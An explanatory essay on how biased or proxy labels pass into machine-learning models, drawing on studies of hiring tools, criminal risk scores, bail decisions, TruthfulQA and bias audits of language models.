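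*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the famous example of Amazon's software for scoring job applicants from one to five stars. A team began work on it in 2014 and built 500 models, which learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had found that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon removed the effect of these terms, but it couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't use others in the same way, and it disbanded the team by early 2017.

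The account of Amazon's recruiting tool comes from a news report based on five anonymous sources, with no published data. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The sources said that, besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs.

The usual explanation, that Amazon's models copied biased hiring, is plausible but unproven. A shortage of women in the files wouldn't by itself make the models penalize the word "women's". If 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10% of each, the word carries no information about who gets hired. The models would penalize it if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, or if they scored applicants by how closely they resembled past applicants. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable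 Rubric Embeddings*, suggest another possibility: the models may have lacked some job-relevant fact correlated with gender and used gendered words as a proxy for it.

Isley and colleagues tested how a known bias passes from records to a model. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which staff had scored from 4 to 20, and altered the scores by raising men's and lowering women's by an average of b points. They then trained models on the text of the applications, without any field for gender. To measure the bias, they compared the model's scores for male and female versions of the same application. Their theory gives

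gap in favour of men = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

The first number is the gap with unaltered scores, which slightly favoured women. The 0.91 measures how clearly the text reveals gender, on a scale where 1 means perfectly. With b = 1, the male version scores about 1.2 points higher. With b = 2.5, a programme that admitted the top fifth would have admitted almost no women, and the average quality of those admitted would have fallen too.

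Removing names, pronouns and similar clues was not enough, because a model could still tell men from women with an AUC of 0.81. Scoring each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant, and training only on those scores, almost eliminated the gap between the male and female versions. But when the researchers instead injected a bias towards economics, business and engineering graduates, the quality of the class declined as the bias grew, because a student's subject was one of the criteria.

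*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent American employers some 40,000 invented résumés for applicants of different ages. Employers called back 19% of young applicants and 14% of middle-aged and older ones. Because the researchers had designed the résumés to show comparable skills, the difference measures discrimination.

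Sariola and colleagues trained models to copy these decisions and compared false positive rates, or how often a model picked applicants labeled "no callback". A common remedy is to delete rejected older applicants from the training data until the callback rates match. The team also tried repairing the labels. They estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chances, then switched the labels most likely due to age until the two rates were equal.

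| Training labels | Test labels | Gap in favour of the young, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | 3.8 points |
| Equal rates by deletion | As recorded | −3.1 points |
| Equal rates by deletion | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

Measured on the recorded labels, the common remedy seems to overcorrect and favour older people, because an older applicant whom an employer rejected for age counts as a false positive whenever the model picks them. Measured on repaired labels, the same kind of model still favours the young, by 9.5 points for a neural network. The last row somewhat overstates how well the new method works, since the researchers repaired the training and test labels by the same procedure. All the models were weak, with an AUC of roughly 0.6, so most of what decided a callback was not in the data.

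Averages can hide a problem in deployed systems as well. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines four million applications screened by pymetrics, whose models score applicants on how they play online games. For each job, a model learns to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in pymetrics's database. American regulators become concerned when one group's selection rate is below four fifths of another's. Over all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when each job was checked separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, after a correction for the number of tests, even though the company tried to remove such disparities from every model. The models could have produced this result by copying the existing staff, or it could come from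 differences in how groups play the games. Selection rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

An auditor who has no better record to compare with can still run a weaker check. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes testing whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than something it should not predict, such as gender. In an admissions example, a model passed the test for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference.

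### Arrests as a measure of crime

Courts use models that estimate whether a person will commit another crime. Nobody has a complete record of crimes, so developers use rearrest as a proxy label. Suppose 30% of people released in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police catch 20% of the reoffenders in the first and 40% in the second. The records will show rearrest rates of 6% and 12%, and a model trained on them will rate people from the second neighbourhood as twice as likely to reoffend.

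*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) applies this argument to race: police often patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same amount of crime there leads to more arrests. The argument is a good one for drug crime, as in the Oakland simulation, but the evidence for violent crime is less clear. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested for assault and robbery. One proposed reason is that police put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes against Black victims. If so, a model trained on arrests for these crimes would understate the risk from Black offenders compared with White ones, and would reflect a failure to protect Black victims.

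The size and even the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes the analysis included. Arrest rates also varied greatly by place and type of offence, and the paper warns that models may severely underestimate the risk from some groups, such as sex offenders. The safest conclusion is that arrests are a poor measure of violent crime and that the direction of the error can't be assumed.

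Developers can sometimes reduce the damage by giving a model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when this helps. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) restates one of their results, that an input is better left out if, given the other inputs, it is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Suppose reoffending is 30% in the first neighbourhood and 28% in the second, with the same chances of arrest as before. The recorded rates are then 6% and 11%, which makes the safer neighbourhood look riskier, so the model does better without neighbourhood as an input.

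If the true rates had been 30% and 60%, the neighbourhood would have predicted crime in the right direction and the rule would not apply. To use the rule, a developer has to know something about true crime rates, which the records don't provide. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate reoffending for their own test on real rearrest data.

### When a model beats the people it learned from

A model trained on human judgements can be more accurate than the people who made them. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test results whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. On average, the formulas still matched the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with a correlation of 0.31 against 0.28.

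A clinician who is tired, or has just seen a striking case, may judge the same test results differently on another day. Fitting a formula to clinicians' judgments averages out these random errors. The resulting improvement may have little to do with the clinicians' expertise, though. Robyn Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that giving every test score equal weight did better still, at 0.34, and that a formula fitted to the real diagnoses reached 0.46.

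A model that copies a judge's average behaviour can be more accurate than the judge overall and still treat some people more unfairly, because averaging removes random errors but not a prejudice that the judge applies every time. Suppose applicants' true merit varies by about 3 points, an interviewer's mood adds a random error of about 2, and the interviewer gives women 1 point less than equally good men. If half the applicants are women, the interviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with merit, while a model that copied the interviewer's average behaviour would reach 0.99. But the interviewer's moods sometimes favour women, so a woman outscores an equally good man about 36% of the time. The model would never score her above him.

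Training a model to copy a judge's decisions helps when the judge's errors are mostly random and the files contain most of the information the judge was right to use. If the errors are mostly systematic, the developer needs a different label.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined how judges in New York decide whether to jail defendants before trial. The law there tells judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court. The researchers trained a model on whether released defendants returned, not on what judges had thought of them. In simulations, following the model's ranking could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model ranked as riskiest, and over half of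 those released failed to appear.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so simply comparing the model's decisions with the judges' would have been uninformative. The researchers instead relied on the fact that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the model choose which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's.

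This is strong evidence that a model can improve on past decisions, under conditions that many organisations can't meet. Past decisions must vary enough to show what happens to borderline cases. The outcome must be what the organisation cares about, and someone must record it the same way for everyone. A missed court date comes close to meeting these requirements for an outcome, because the court itself notes who is absent, whereas rearrest depends on where police look. The health algorithm also learned from outcomes instead of doctors' opinions, but its outcome was cost rather than health. The bail result is a simulation, so it can't show how judges would respond to the model's advice.

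### False beliefs learned from text

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text, so its labels are whatever people wrote. If most passages about cracking your knuckles warn of arthritis, "arthritis" is the best prediction, whether or not knuckle cracking causes it. More text of the same kind won't remove a widespread misconception, because the error is systematic.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that many people get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, although they did better on most other tests, as one would expect if they had learned common wrong answers more thoroughly. The 58% score understates the model's truthfulness on ordinary questions, because the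 researchers tried many of the draft questions on OpenAI's GPT-3 and dropped most of those it answered correctly.

Medical writing contains similar errors. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions, five times each. The questions concerned kidney function, lung capacity, skin thickness and other topics on which doctors have held false beliefs about race. Every model repeated such beliefs in some answers, and the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The 45 answers per model are enough to show that the errors occurred, but too few to give a good estimate of how often. Medical writing gave the models many examples to copy. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) counts at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity, and medical societies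 began seriously reconsidering them only around 2019.

#### What later training changes

After the first stage, developers train a model further on answers that people or other models have rated. The usual method rewards highly rated answers but penalises the model for moving far from what it learned before. In the ideal case,

new odds of the false answer = old odds × e^(−g/β)

Here g is how much higher raters score the true answer than the false one, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose g/β is 3, which divides the odds of the false answer by about 20. If the model used to repeat the arthritis myth 70% of the time, it now repeats it about 10% of the time. But if someone phrases the question in a way that would have made the old model repeat the myth 95% of the time, perhaps by taking the myth for granted, the new model repeats it 49% of the time. The training makes the false answer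 less likely without erasing what the model learned, so an unusual question can bring it back. The method also relies on raters who know the truth, since raters who share a misconception will reward it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives direct evidence that such training helps. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before this training, but much better after it. Scores on this test have since become harder to interpret. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. Turner and Kurzeja also showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a few simple rules, applied without looking at the question, could identify the right answer in the multiple-choice version almost 80% of the time.

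A newer test compares older and newer models on hiring bias, for which there is no answer key to memorise. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each of 24,024 pairs differed only in whether their name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, close to the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment had found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, four showed no significant difference and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

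Gao and colleagues think that later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutral. This fits OpenAI's models, which went from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 points in favour of Black names and then to no clear gap. But the researchers had only one model from 2023 and tested no model both before and after its later training, so different text in the first stage of training could also explain the change. If their explanation is right, developers replaced one systematic error with another, and an audit that tested only for the old bias would have missed the new one.

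The format of an audit's questions also affects its findings. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) tested models on medical decisions after this kind of training. The models did not use slurs, but when they had to choose between patients, they tended to give lower priority to poorer patients and those from some racial groups. The paper argues that such comparisons reveal more than questions about one patient at a time. The audit by Gao and colleagues showed the models one applicant at a time and allowed only "yes" or "no", so even the models with no clear gap might favour one group when ranking many applications.
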